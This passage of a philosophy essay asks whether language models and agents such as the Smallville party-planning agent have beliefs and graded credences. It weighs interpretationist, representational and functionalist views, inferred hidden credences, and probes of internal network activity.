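*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) considers *language agents*, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans. Its example is a group of agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it met all the residents, invited them and asked what activities they would like.

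They argue that the agent has beliefs and desires on most theories. If belief is a disposition to act and to draw conclusions, the agent has the right dispositions. It also has beliefs on an interpretationist view, because its many conversations make little sense unless it wants to give a party. On representational theories, a belief is an inner representation with the right content and causal powers, and the agent qualifies because its memory contains English sentences that affect what it does. The main exceptions are Schwitzgebel's view, if the agent isn't conscious, and versions of functionalism that define belief by the way human minds work.

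This is a good argument about outright belief, but it doesn't show that the agent has credences. A memory file might contain the sentence "There is a 70% chance that Maria will come to the party". That would be a belief *about* a probability, and the file need not store any belief more strongly than another.

The hidden number that Smolin and Wilder infer comes in degrees. For an interpretationist, their success in inferring it is close to direct evidence of credences. On the same view, there may be no fact about a weak model's precise credence, because no number predicts its answers well.

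A strict behaviourist would say that if all of a model's dispositions fit a credence of 0.2, there is nothing more to discover. But sixteen questions test only a few of its dispositions, and GPT-5-nano's failure to abstain shows how badly the others might fit.

The results are encouraging for a functionalist, but indirect. A functionalist wants a state inside the model that responds to evidence and causes the answers, whereas the hidden number is part of a statistical description. A machine like Block's could give all the same answers by looking them up. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

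### Patterns inside the network

Researchers have also looked for beliefs in the network itself. They train a second program, called a *probe*, to judge from the network's internal activity whether a sentence the network is processing is true. Keeling and Street report that such probes do better than chance, so the activity contains information about truth. That isn't enough to show belief, since tree rings contain information about past rainfall and trees have no beliefs. Keeling and Street add that a probe would also work if it detected desires that happened to match the truth. Even a pattern that represents a sentence as true may not represent how confident the model is in it.

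On a functionalist view, the pattern is a credence only if it also affects what the model does. Yamin and colleagues say their tests apply a criterion of "use" from the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, but the tests examine only a model's outputs. Researchers with access to the network could test for use more directly by strengthening the pattern for "this patient has kidney disease" without changing the patient's profile. If the pattern is a credence, the model should then state a higher probability, accept bets on the disease at worse odds and draw different conclusions about treatment. If only the stated probability rose, the pattern would have more to do with how the model expresses confidence than with how confident it is.

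Smolin and Wilder's questions come close to Elliott's imagined experiment on Robo, since they change the costs given in the instructions while keeping the evidence the same. But the answers alone don't show whether anything inside the model also stays the same.
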